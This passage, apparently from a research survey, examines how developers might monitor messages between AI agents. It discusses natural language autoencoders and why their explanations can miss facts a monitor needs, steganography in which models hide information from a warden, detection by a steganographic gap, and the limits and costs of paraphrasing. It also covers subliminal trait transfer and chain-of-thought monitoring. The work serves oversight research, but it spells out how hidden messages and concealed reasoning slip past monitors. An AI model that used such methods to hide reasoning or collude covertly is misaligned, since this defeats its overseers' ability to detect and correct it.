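1. Only the sender has the necessary information, and the sender of text knows as much about the receiver's question as the sender of vectors.
2. Both receivers get the same amount of training in using their type of message.
3. The two systems have the same limit on time or computation, and the researchers vary the length of the messages.
4. The text agents can write freely, quote their sources or use an exact notation.
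5. Both types of message go through the swap with another question's message.

Even then, the choice of task would matter. Most of these experiments gave the sender facts that already existed as text, so a quotation could preserve them completely. The better case for vectors is information the sender has worked out but not written down, such as a half-finished plan or its uncertainty about several possible causes. To show that text loses this information, vectors would have to beat a careful written account of it, and the advantage would have to disappear when the receiver gets vectors from another problem. The experiment should also give a monitor the same written accounts, to measure how much oversight a developer would lose in exchange for any improvement.

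## Turning a vector into English and back

Swapping messages shows whether a receiver uses a vector, but not how well words could have described it. To test that, one model can describe the vector in English and a second can rebuild it from the description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues call this pair of models a natural language autoencoder (NLA). They built it to study single models, but it also measures how much of a vector can be recovered from an English description.

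### How the two models learn

The vector is an activation h from one layer of the model under study, usually about two-thirds of the way through, at one token position. Both halves of the NLA are modified copies of that model:

1. The verbaliser gets a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with h in place of one token's embedding.
2. It writes an explanation z of four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all.
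3. The reconstructor reads z, but neither h nor the original text, and outputs a vector ĥ.
4. The training program compares ĥ with h and updates both models.

An unmodified copy writes nonsense at step 2 because it was not trained to read a hidden state as if it were a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote summaries of what a language model might be "thinking" at the end of each. These were educated guesses, since Claude never saw the activations. The verbaliser learned to produce the summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.

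After that, the verbaliser learns only from a reward, like the first translator in the French-English-German chain. It samples explanations of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those with the highest reward, −‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression.

The reward depends only on the reconstruction, which can cause language drift. In early runs without the warm start, some NLAs wrote garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Training therefore also includes a penalty, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. It compares the verbaliser's next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start. Lee and colleagues' language-model penalty only checked whether a message was probable English. This one also depends on the activation, so it discourages fluent descriptions that the warm-started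 verbaliser would not have given for that vector.

### What variance explained measures

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score an NLA by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Suppose an activation consisted of just three independent numbers, for the topic, the writing style and whether the model is about to skip a safety check. Their variances are 7, 2.9 and 0.1, so always guessing the average gives an expected squared error of 10. The score then depends on which of the three the explanation conveys:

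| The explanation conveys | Remaining error | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Topic | 3 | 0.70 |
| Topic and style | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Only the plan to skip the check | 9.9 | 0.01 |

Real NLAs reached about 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

That is a lot to preserve in so little text. At the rate Zhong and colleagues measured for short stories, 500 tokens carry about 1,850 bits, less than 3% of the storage a state of 4,096 numbers takes up. But the score weights each part of the vector by how much it varies, not by how much the model needs it for its task, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that English kept 70% of what the model needs. An explanation can score 0.99 and leave out the one fact a safety monitor needs. The missing part may also be useless,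 like the features that Wenzel's text channel lost without getting worse at the tasks.

A verbaliser could also score fairly well just by quoting the text the model had been reading, so a high score need not reflect anything the model has worked out. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of that text instead of an explanation, and it reached 0.64.

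### A language switch and some invented quotations

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to a conversation in which the model had switched to Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The prompt contained the word "vodka", but the explanations mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In five transcripts with five different languages, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model later switched to and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data and then found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

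In this case the explanations supplied a theme, and the researchers could check it without the NLA. Individual statements are much less reliable. In an explanation of a rhyme about a carrot, the verbaliser quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

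### Why a high score can't guarantee true words

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that reconstruction scores can't detect one kind of false explanation at all. The proof takes a working NLA and changes only what its words mean:

1. Choose a rule σ that changes texts consistently and can be undone. For example, it might exchange "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur.
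2. The old verbaliser writes z. The new one writes σ(z), the same explanation with the words exchanged.
3. The new reconstructor first applies the reverse rule, σ⁻¹, and then does what the old reconstructor R did.
4. It therefore outputs R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z), the same vector as before.
5. This holds for every activation, so the variance explained is also the same.

A conversation about trademarks now gets an explanation about copyright. The reconstructor recovers the right vector, but a person who reads the explanation believes something false. Similarly, the translators used "punk" for "child", and nobody could detect this from their German score either.

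The proof shows only what could happen, and Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and readability may go together in practice. The penalty for departing from the warm start should make such swaps less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that their reconstructors mostly relied on ordinary meanings.

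But these safeguards depend on a sound warm start. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner replaced Claude's guesses with implausible statements. After training, 99.3% of the resulting NLA's statements were still implausible, but it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the standard version. Even for the standard version, the judge model rated only 7.6% of claims plausible, down from 21% after the warm start.

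### Finding the right conversation but not the right facts

Denamganaï then tested how much information a monitor gets from real explanations, using released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The activations came from near the end of real chatbot conversations, 96 for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, a model wrote a short true account of some aspect of it. A monitor that saw only the NLA's explanation had to rank this account above up to eight false ones.

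In the easier version, which Denamganaï calls identification, the false accounts described other conversations. In the harder version, called discrimination, they were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed, for example by replacing "reality-shifting" with "time-traveling".

Some false accounts are easy to spot without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore also gave each monitor the explanation of a different conversation and used that score as a floor:

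gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

The score is the share of false accounts that the monitor ranks below the true one. On identification, most monitors that read the explanation or the activation gained 58–74% for Qwen. These are the discrimination results for Qwen when the monitor was a DeepSeek language model:

| Evidence | True account | Score | Floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Original wording | 61.5% | 56.3% | 12.0% |
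| Explanation | Paraphrased | 59.1% | 53.3% | 12.5% |
| Transcript | Original wording | 99.9% | 60.3% | 99.7% |
| Transcript | Paraphrased | 96.5% | 57.5% | 91.8% |

The gain was about 25% with Gemma's explanations. A monitor could therefore usually match an explanation to its conversation, but could barely tell which of the explanation's claims were true.

Denamganaï tested whether the verbaliser and reconstructor shared a private code. For Qwen, a reconstructor from the Gemma NLA discriminated about as well as Qwen's own, so a private code doesn't explain the failure. Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage with the original wording, but Gemma's explanations also discriminated poorly.

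Denamganaï's preferred explanation is that training never requires the verbaliser to rule out alternatives. The training resembles a referential game in which the receiver reconstructs the target instead of picking it from a set of candidates, so a description that fits several similar conversations can still get a good reward.

The comparison with the transcript is somewhat unfair to the NLA, though. The explanation describes one vector from one position, which may not contain every detail of the conversation. When Denamganaï trained a simple probe to recover the conversation's content from the activation, the probe gained only 17% on the original wording, so some details may have been missing from the activation or hard to extract from it. The transcript's near-perfect result is also partly due to the test's design, because a model reading the transcript had already filtered out false accounts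 it could not reject.

### A hint that no explanation mentioned

Denamganaï's other experiment is closer to the situation in which a monitor needs an NLA, because the transcript alone doesn't contain the information the monitor needs. The two models answered multiple-choice questions without writing any reasoning, and some prompts contained a hint, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (X)."

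Suppose the model answers B when there is no hint. If the hint says a professor recommends D and the model switches to D, the hint caused the answer. If the hint says the professor recommends B and the model stays with B, the hint probably didn't cause the answer. In both cases, a monitor sees a hint followed by an answer that matches it. To distinguish the two cases, the monitor would need the run without the hint, which it never sees.

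The activations contained information about whether a case was hint-driven. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled examples) scored a hint-driven case higher than a control case 72–73% of the time for Qwen and 76–87% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and monitors that read the explanations gained at most 8%.

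English can easily express "The model is following the professor's hint", but the verbaliser had learned to write about other things, much as the models that summarised medical records left out facts they could easily have copied. If following a hint changes the activation only slightly, mentioning it would do little to improve the reconstruction.

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model under study knows it is being tested. Denamganaï gave Gemma's oracle one general request, "Describe this text." With the oracle's answers, the DeepSeek monitor gained 19% on discrimination, less than with the NLA, and no more than 5% on the hint task. This was a weak test of oracles, because nobody asked about the hint. But specific questions have their own risks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their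 oracles' scores by 10%, and that oracles sometimes made up confident answers. A question such as "Is the user Russian?" also suggests an answer that the oracle could guess, whereas the NLA in the language-switching case mentioned Russian without being asked about it.

### Auditing successes and better training

NLAs have nevertheless helped with audits. In one test, Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known errors in the model that scored its answers during training, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind Haiku's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, while auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

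This result is compatible with Denamganaï's because the tasks differed. The auditor had to identify a theme, and it could read explanations at many positions and question the model to test its ideas. Denamganaï's monitors had to determine a detail from one explanation. But even the best auditors missed the motive in at least 85% of runs, so an auditor's failure to find a motive is weak evidence that the model has none.

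Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Anthropic reports that explanations indicated test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the signs of awareness stayed level or became rarer. Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state tracking only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. The experiments show that the explanations respond to something real, but "the model believes this is a test" is one interpretation among several.

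Bazzani and Mossing tried to improve the method in November 2026, using Qwen3-8B. Their verbaliser received activations from 28 layers and a summary vector of the earlier positions. At the end of training, Claude Opus 4.8 also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This improved results on most of their tests and made claims about the text more accurate. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the explanations became vague, since a vague claim is less likely to be false, so they used this reward only for the last 50 of the 550 steps.

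One of their findings supports Denamganaï's argument about reconstruction scores. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations became less useful for telling when a book was written or how the model solved a maths problem, while the reconstructions kept getting better.

They also tested whether explanations revealed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor the new design improved the explanations in this respect. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe did detect such information, but in different models and with different hints.

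NLAs can also make information easier to use. When Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess an essay writer's native language or a book's period, it was usually more accurate from explanations of its own activations than from the text. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the explanations had more usable information for Qwen3-8B. The advantage depends on a weak reader, though, as Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

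### Reading the vectors that agents send

None of these studies applied an NLA to a message between agents, but some of their results bear on whether it would work. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen had to look up a fact or check a status with a broken tool. The researchers kept the cases where it invented a result and did not admit it, so an agent that received its written report would have seen only a confident answer. Some explanations of Qwen's activations still contained phrases such as "mock license records", and transcripts without an invention caused false alarms only about 1% of the time.

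In a system such as LatentMAS, a monitor could run an NLA on the sender's hidden states before they reach the next agent. But these NLAs were trained on activations that models produce while reading ordinary text, and the vectors from a series of latent reasoning steps may differ considerably from those. Interlat and Cache-to-Cache also pass their vectors through trained networks, so the resulting vectors may need their own NLA.

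There is some evidence that NLAs still work when a model changes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

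Invented details would be a bigger problem on a vector link. Anthropic points out that a reader can easily catch false claims about a text by checking the text, but reasoning steps in vectors have no text to check. A developer could instead edit the explanation and see whether behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this within a single model that was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The change worked about half the time. A developer could do the same between agents by editing the explanation of a message and watching what the receiver does.

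Messages can also be broken into a fixed set of features. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (Wu and Zhu, 2026) tests this on Vision Wormhole, a system that passes vectors between different models that process images and text. Each message has 1,026 positions of 512 numbers and takes up 2,052 kilobytes. Wu and Zhu trained a sparse autoencoder, the type of network that Wenzel used, to describe each position with 4 of 4,096 possible features. This made each message 128 times smaller, at 16 kilobytes, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell only from 49.85% to 49.77%.

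Only 50 of the 4,096 features were ever active. A monitor could track that many but could not yet read them, because Wu and Zhu do not work out what the features mean. They also do not test whether changing one alters the receiver's behaviour, and they warn that the small number may be a by-product of how they trained the autoencoder. Much of the saving may also have a simpler cause, since the meaningful content sits in 18 of the positions, and sending only those at half precision would take 18 kilobytes.

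The stable accuracy is also hard to interpret. Wu and Zhu compared compressed messages only with full ones, and the swap tests on LatentMAS showed that a receiver can do equally well with a message about another question. If the full messages barely affected accuracy, compressing them would do little harm.

Another obstacle is that NLAs can use up to 500 tokens to describe each position. Describing a CacheBack message of 30,000 positions could therefore take 15 million tokens, far more than the written report it replaced. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of up to 256 neighbouring positions and described the average, which would reduce the CacheBack message to about 120 explanations. Averaging made invented results easier to detect, as long as the window was no longer than the invented passage. But it made secret words harder to recover, because they showed up mainly at a single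 position. It might hide a brief instruction to skip a safety check just as easily.

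## Hidden information in readable messages

Readable text can carry information that a monitor misses, even though the monitor doesn't have to translate vectors before reading it. An agent that reports a fault can write "Machine 2 has stopped", "The second machine is down" or "Machine 2 isn't running". If it has eight equally suitable wordings, its choice among them can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits on top of the literal meaning. Ten such sentences can carry 30 bits, enough to pick out one of about a billion prearranged messages. Hiding information inside a message that looks ordinary is called steganography.

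The entropy of a model's answers limits how much they can hide. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) gives the average entropy of a Llama 2 model's answers as 783 bits for open-ended requests (about 1,270 characters per answer) and 521 bits for maths questions (about 810 characters). These figures cover choices of content, such as which example to give, as well as wording. A sender whose answers must vary in the usual way can't hide more than this on average, because each hidden message needs a different answer. The hidden text can be as long as the visible text, according to *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025).

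### The prisoners' problem

*On the limits of steganography* traces the scientific study of steganography to a puzzle that Simmons posed in 1983. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. The warden reads all their letters and will put them in solitary confinement if he finds anything encrypted. Encryption would hide the plan but not the fact that they have a secret, so their letters have to look innocent. The warden knows their method but not the secret key they share.

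Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Innocent letters follow a distribution P_C and letters with hidden content follow P_S. The security of the method depends on the divergence between the two:

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)].

If D is zero, the two kinds of letter are statistically identical, so reading them gives the warden no clue. If D is at most ε, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε).

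Suppose half of Alice's letters with hidden content contain a garbled word that never occurs in innocent letters, and the other half look exactly like innocent ones. Then D is 1 bit. A warden who acts only on garbled words misses half of the letters with hidden content, which is the best the formula allows. If Alice sends ten such letters independently, the chance that none contains a garbled word is 1 in 1,024. Collecting many messages therefore helps a monitor unless D is exactly zero.

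To use this definition, the warden has to know what innocent letters look like. Cachin warns that a formal result is only as good as its model of real messages. For example, perfectly encrypted text looks like random digits, so it would be undetectable if prisoners normally sent each other random digits. But no warden would allow that.

Language models make the problem harder. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting a sample of reasoning without hidden messages is circular, because one would first have to know which reasoning has none. Normal text also differs between models and training methods, so a sample from one model may not suit another. For agents that use tools, *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) adds that the hidden signal could be in the timing of messages or in the agents' actions, and that a capable model can change these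 as it works.

Without a reference sample, odd text is an unreliable sign of hidden content, because hidden content can look normal and odd text can be a harmless result of training. OpenAI's o3, for example, has used strange words in its reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues consider it unclear whether those words meant anything. Methods for hiding information in text have also improved. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) count 148 such methods and 60 countermeasures, and describe a shift from rules of thumb to provable security.

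### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues therefore look at what a message enables its readers to do. They compare the receiver with a trusted reader, a model of similar ability that does not know any code. Both attempt the same task with and without the message. The steganographic gap is the difference between their improvements:

gap = (receiver with message − receiver without) − (trusted reader with message − trusted reader without).

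Suppose a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 40% to 80% and the trusted reader's from 40% to 60%. The receiver improves by 40 percentage points and the trusted reader by 20, so the gap is 20 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap of 20/40 = 0.5, which means the trusted reader could not use half of the information that the receiver could use.

This measure needs no sample of innocent text, and it can detect a hidden message even when the wording is statistically indistinguishable from such text. It depends on how useful the hidden information is, not how much there is. A single hidden bit that signals whether to skip a safety check could produce a large gap on a test of that decision, while a hidden poem might produce no gap.

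A monitor must be able to copy the message and replay it to both readers in a setting where their actions do no harm. The effect must also appear during the test, because the measured gap may be zero if the receiver stores an instruction and acts on it a month later. A receiver that suspects a test could also deliberately do badly, although Anwar and colleagues think this is hard to do convincingly if the receiver does not know which trusted reader the monitor is using.

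A positive gap can arise without deliberate hiding. The receiver may be a better reader than the monitor, or training may have given ordinary words a private meaning, as it did with "punk" in the translation chain. If the gap remains when the monitor tries several strong trusted readers, a difference in general ability is less likely to explain it.

### Detection experiments

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on a single model that acted as both sender and receiver by reading back its own reasoning. Models were not yet good at hiding information, so the researchers created the hidden content artificially. In one test, the receiver saw plain reasoning while the trusted reader saw a version with some words in cipher. As the share of words in cipher rose from none to all, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.

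In another test, models learned to use code words while keeping track of a series of coin flips:

| Receiver's code | What the trusted reader knew | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four words | None of them | 0.92 |
| Four words | Two of them | 0.29 |
| Two words | Neither | 0.70 |
| Either code | The same code | About 0 |

In both the second and third rows, the trusted reader lacked two code words, but the gaps were very different. A reader that already knows part of a code may be able to guess the rest. So a monitor has to measure how well a trusted reader does rather than infer it from how much of the code the reader has been taught.

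The choice of reader matters in other ways too. A small model may improve more than the receiver because it needs more help with the task. If the small model's score goes from 20% to 70% in the earlier example, the gap is −10 points, even if the message contains something the small model missed. Anwar and colleagues saw negative gaps like this with a 3-billion-parameter reader. In a test with reasoning in cipher where the receiver was a version of GPT-4.1, readers based on GPT-4.1 did better than readers based on the newer GPT-5. This supports the suggestion from Carmeli and colleagues' results that a monitor from the same family can have an advantage.

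Giving the trusted reader more time to reason also narrowed the gap for the coin flips, and the reader more often worked out explicitly what the code words meant. A monitor given little time to reason, to save money, may therefore miss hidden information that the same model could find with more time.

The result also depends on the question the monitor asks. Anwar and colleagues applied a cipher that changed words but not numbers, and inserted statements such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the reasoning. The gap for predicting the answer stayed near zero, because the numbers were enough to predict it. The gap for detecting the statements rose sharply as more words were in cipher. A monitor who tested only how well the answer could be predicted would have concluded that nothing was hidden. Anwar and colleagues recommend testing several questions, each based on a specific threat,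 but a monitor still has to think of the right threats.

Another experiment shows that a gap of zero does not make a message acceptable. A model summarised loan applications and then made decisions from the summaries alone. In the biased training data, nationality determined the right answer, while the applicants' finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. The model learned not to mention nationality, but its summaries still favoured one group. Both the trained model and an ordinary one predicted 88% of the decisions from the summaries, so there was no positive gap, but neither could work out the applicants' nationality from them. A monitor would have seen which decision each summary favoured, but not the improper reason for it.

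In an earlier version of this experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, much longer training turned the open signal into one that the trained model could read better than an ordinary model could. A monitor may therefore need to repeat the measurement during training, as with other kinds of language drift.

### Rewriting the message

If hidden information depends on the exact wording, a developer can have another model paraphrase each message before the receiver gets it. To measure how much would survive, Roger and Greenblatt used software and existing models to hide random bits in answers, had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the answers, and then tried to recover the bits. In most of the tests GPT-4, the stronger model, wrote the original answers, because the paraphrasing model should be too weak to recognise a hidden message and preserve it.

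If a message has n bits and survives intact in a fraction f of cases, they estimate the capacity as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)].

Several methods could hide multiple bits in an answer without making the answer noticeably worse. After paraphrasing, the capacity for hidden information was almost always below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. That is very little compared with the hundreds of bits of entropy in a typical answer.

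An average can hide rare successes, though. If a 30-bit message gets through once in 15 attempts and is otherwise lost completely, the formula gives only about 1.6 bits per answer, even though two agents that can try many times could exchange the whole message. The measurement also covers only the methods Roger and Greenblatt tried in 2023. They expected their programs to be better at hiding than the models of the time, but warned that later models might find better methods.

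They also described cases where they expected paraphrasing to fail. If information is hidden in an answer's choice of example, a weak model may be unable to find an equally good replacement. If it is hidden in the order of two commands in code, the model may be unable to determine whether they can be safely swapped.

Anwar and colleagues confirmed this problem in 2026 with six artificial codes in loan summaries. The information was in the formatting for two of the codes, in the wording for two and in the meaning for two, for instance in how favourably the summary interpreted a fact. They tried a light paraphraser, adapted from one that Anthropic had used, and a thorough one with instructions to disrupt every possible hiding place. The table gives the range for each pair of codes:

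| Where the information was | Receiver's accuracy, original | After light rewriting | After thorough rewriting | Gap in points, original | Gap after thorough rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% | 34 to 52 | 8 to 13 |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% | 27 to 28 | −32 to −21 |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% | 28 to 48 | 30 to 42 |

Guessing would be right half the time. The light paraphraser removed only one of the six codes completely. The thorough one was much better at removing information hidden in formatting and wording, where it sometimes misled the receiver so badly that the trusted reader outperformed it. Neither could remove information hidden in the meaning, and a perfect paraphraser couldn't either, since its job is to preserve meaning.

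The steganographic gap detected all six codes in the original summaries, though it exaggerated at least one. The style of those summaries was unfamiliar to the trusted reader, which got only 48% of the decisions right. When it rewrote the summaries in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, which reduced the gap from 52 points to about 35. The researchers had planted all six codes, and codes that develop on their own may be less tidy and easier to disrupt.

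Rewriting can also help the trusted reader instead of hindering the receiver. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to paraphrase the coin-flip reasoning, rewarding it for reducing the gap while leaving the receiver's answers unchanged. The paraphrases nearly eliminated the gap by making the reasoning clearer to the trusted reader. This is better for a monitor than destroying the hidden content because it reveals what the receiver was using. But the method requires a known task with correct answers, and the test used a simple code.

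### What rewriting costs honest messages

Most messages between agents presumably contain nothing hidden, but a paraphraser has to rewrite them anyway. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, paraphrasing lowered the quality score of open-ended answers by 8% and hardly affected answers to maths questions. At October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4 added about 5% to the cost. Waiting for the second model was a bigger drawback, as it made each answer take about 50% longer.

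Loan summaries suffered more. A model that compared the originals with the rewritten versions judged that light paraphrasing had preserved the content in 97% of cases and thorough paraphrasing in 84%. The thorough paraphraser made errors such as these:

| Original | After rewriting |
|---|---|
| $11,457 | More than $11,000 |
| Annual expenses of $18,742 | Monthly expenditures of $18,742 |
| 12 years | A decade and a half |
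| Full-time | Permanent |

The second error multiplies the applicant's expenses by twelve. To see whether such changes affected decisions, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code. Overall accuracy fell from 69% to 66%. It rose from 71% to 74% on applications that should have been accepted, but fell from 67% to 59% on those that should have been rejected. Vague wording had removed some warning signs, such as high expenses, so the model approved more loans that it should have rejected.

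A paraphraser placed between agents could weaken a safety warning in the same way. It would also reduce the reliability of the exact quotations and data formats that helped earlier systems. A developer could exempt numbers and quotations from rewriting, but agents could then hide information in them.

The damage paraphrasing does to honest reasoning also makes one test for hidden reasoning hard to interpret. In this test, a developer trains one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrased version. If both copies do equally well, the exact wording may have carried nothing they needed, or the paraphraser may have left the hidden information in place. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged honest reasoning. Anthropic used this test on Claude Opus 4.6, and according to Anwar and colleagues it was the only leading developer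 to have publicly reported a check of this kind by April 2026.

### What models can hide

Roger and Greenblatt showed in 2023 that a model could benefit from hidden reasoning. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to hide an intermediate step in its answers, the share of answers that matched the user's political views rose from 54% to 80%. They doubted that models of the time hid reasoning on their own, because earlier research had found that rewording a model's reasoning did not worsen its answers to maths and logic problems.

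Later evaluations have found growing but uneven abilities. Anwar and colleagues called them "nascent", citing a 2025 study by Zolkowski and colleagues in which models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse in longer or more complex texts. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) similarly distinguishes passing on a finished message from the harder task of working out a problem in hidden steps. It counted an answer as covert if GPT-5-mini gave it a suspicion score of 3 out of 10 or lower, so a stronger monitor, or one that also watched the receiver, might have noticed more.

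*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,200 answers in which three models had tried to hide a message. Earlier studies had mostly checked only whether the intended reader recovered the message. Tailor and colleagues also used software to check whether the message was in the text, and found 168 messages that the reader had missed. In 706 answers, nearly all of them from one model, the message was hidden in a pattern that the instructions had not specified. A monitor that searches only for known patterns could miss such messages.

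The models also differed greatly in how well they recovered hidden messages. Of 158 messages hidden in the same way, one model recovered 157 and another recovered only one. A monitor may therefore miss hidden messages because of the model it uses.

Successful recovery can be misleading too. When the researchers changed one character of the hidden message, the best reader still gave the original message in 44 of 58 cases, possibly because it corrected what looked like a mistake. When they replaced the whole message, it gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was clearly using the hidden content but also guessing at the details.

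Two models may be able to exchange hidden messages without first agreeing on a code. Loupia (2026), in *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles*, reports that GPT-6 Astra deciphered 44 of 50 messages that Claude Fable 5.1 had hidden in images, although the models shared no key and nobody had told Fable how to hide the messages. This suggests that a monitor could use a strong model from another company to read what an agent has hidden, but also that agents from different companies could communicate covertly without preparation. The test used images, so the rate for text may differ.

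In most of these evaluations, researchers asked or trained the models to hide information, so the results show what models can do but not how often they do it unprompted. There is also no known general limit on how much information AI systems can hide in their outputs, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists finding a theoretical bound as an open problem.

### Traits passed on through training data

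Models can also pass on traits through unrelated text without trying to hide anything. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in *Nature* in 2026. In a typical experiment, a teacher model that likes cats writes number sequences. Software removes any reference to cats, and researchers train a student model on the sequences. The student may then answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts.

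This resembles steganography in that a person who reads the numbers finds nothing about cats, but the teacher is not encoding a message for the student to decode. The trait appears only after training has changed the student's parameters, which took 10,000 examples in the experiments in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). These results therefore do not show that an agent would acquire the trait just by reading such numbers in a message at run time.

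The numbers seem to contain a statistical trace of the teacher. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the researchers counted how often the teacher started with each number, then built artificial sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. Students trained on these sequences still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, depending on the trait and the model. Because the draws were random, the remaining effect can't have come from a code in the order of the numbers. The models had only 160 million parameters.

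*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a proposed mechanism in which an instruction to love cats affects the teacher much like adding a fixed vector to its activations, and training on the teacher's output leads the student to learn a similar vector. This would help explain why Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student shared a base model, but mostly not when their base models differed.

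The effect does not always appear. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), one of the models in Cloud and colleagues' study acquired a preference for only some of the animals they tried, although a more sensitive test gave more consistent results. The same paper cites later work in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried traits between different kinds of model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to a common training method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Cloud and colleagues consistently found the effect in OpenAI models they trained through the company's online service, but OpenAI does not disclose that service's training method.

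In a multi-agent system, the risk arises when a developer trains another model on the agents' saved messages. Filtering out suspicious messages might not prevent a trait from spreading, because the messages need not mention it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models often acquire related traits as well, so a developer would have to test the trained model for more than the teacher's known traits.

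## OpenAI's Astra and proposals for keeping communication readable

A language model's chain of thought is a kind of message to itself, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026, a news report about the design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra started a dispute over how long developers can rely on it.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to the notes a person makes while doing a hard maths problem. The model can't finish the problem in one pass, so it writes down an intermediate result and continues from there.

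An earlier pass can influence a later one through the KV cache or through the token it produced. The cache can't carry a result back to an earlier layer. For example, layer 20 can use what the model stored at layer 20 for earlier tokens, but layer 1 can't use layer 20's result. The token can carry information back to the first layer because the model picks it after the last layer and then feeds it in as input. A calculation with more consecutive steps than one pass can handle therefore has to go through at least one token.

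Suppose a model can work out three steps of a twelve-step plan per pass. It needs four passes, so it has to write down at least three intermediate results, which a monitor can read.

This makes the chain of thought similar to a text message between two models, sent by one pass and received by a later one. But the later pass also has the cache, so it gets more information than the monitor does. Two separate models that exchange only text share no cache, so the receiver gets exactly the words that the monitor reads.

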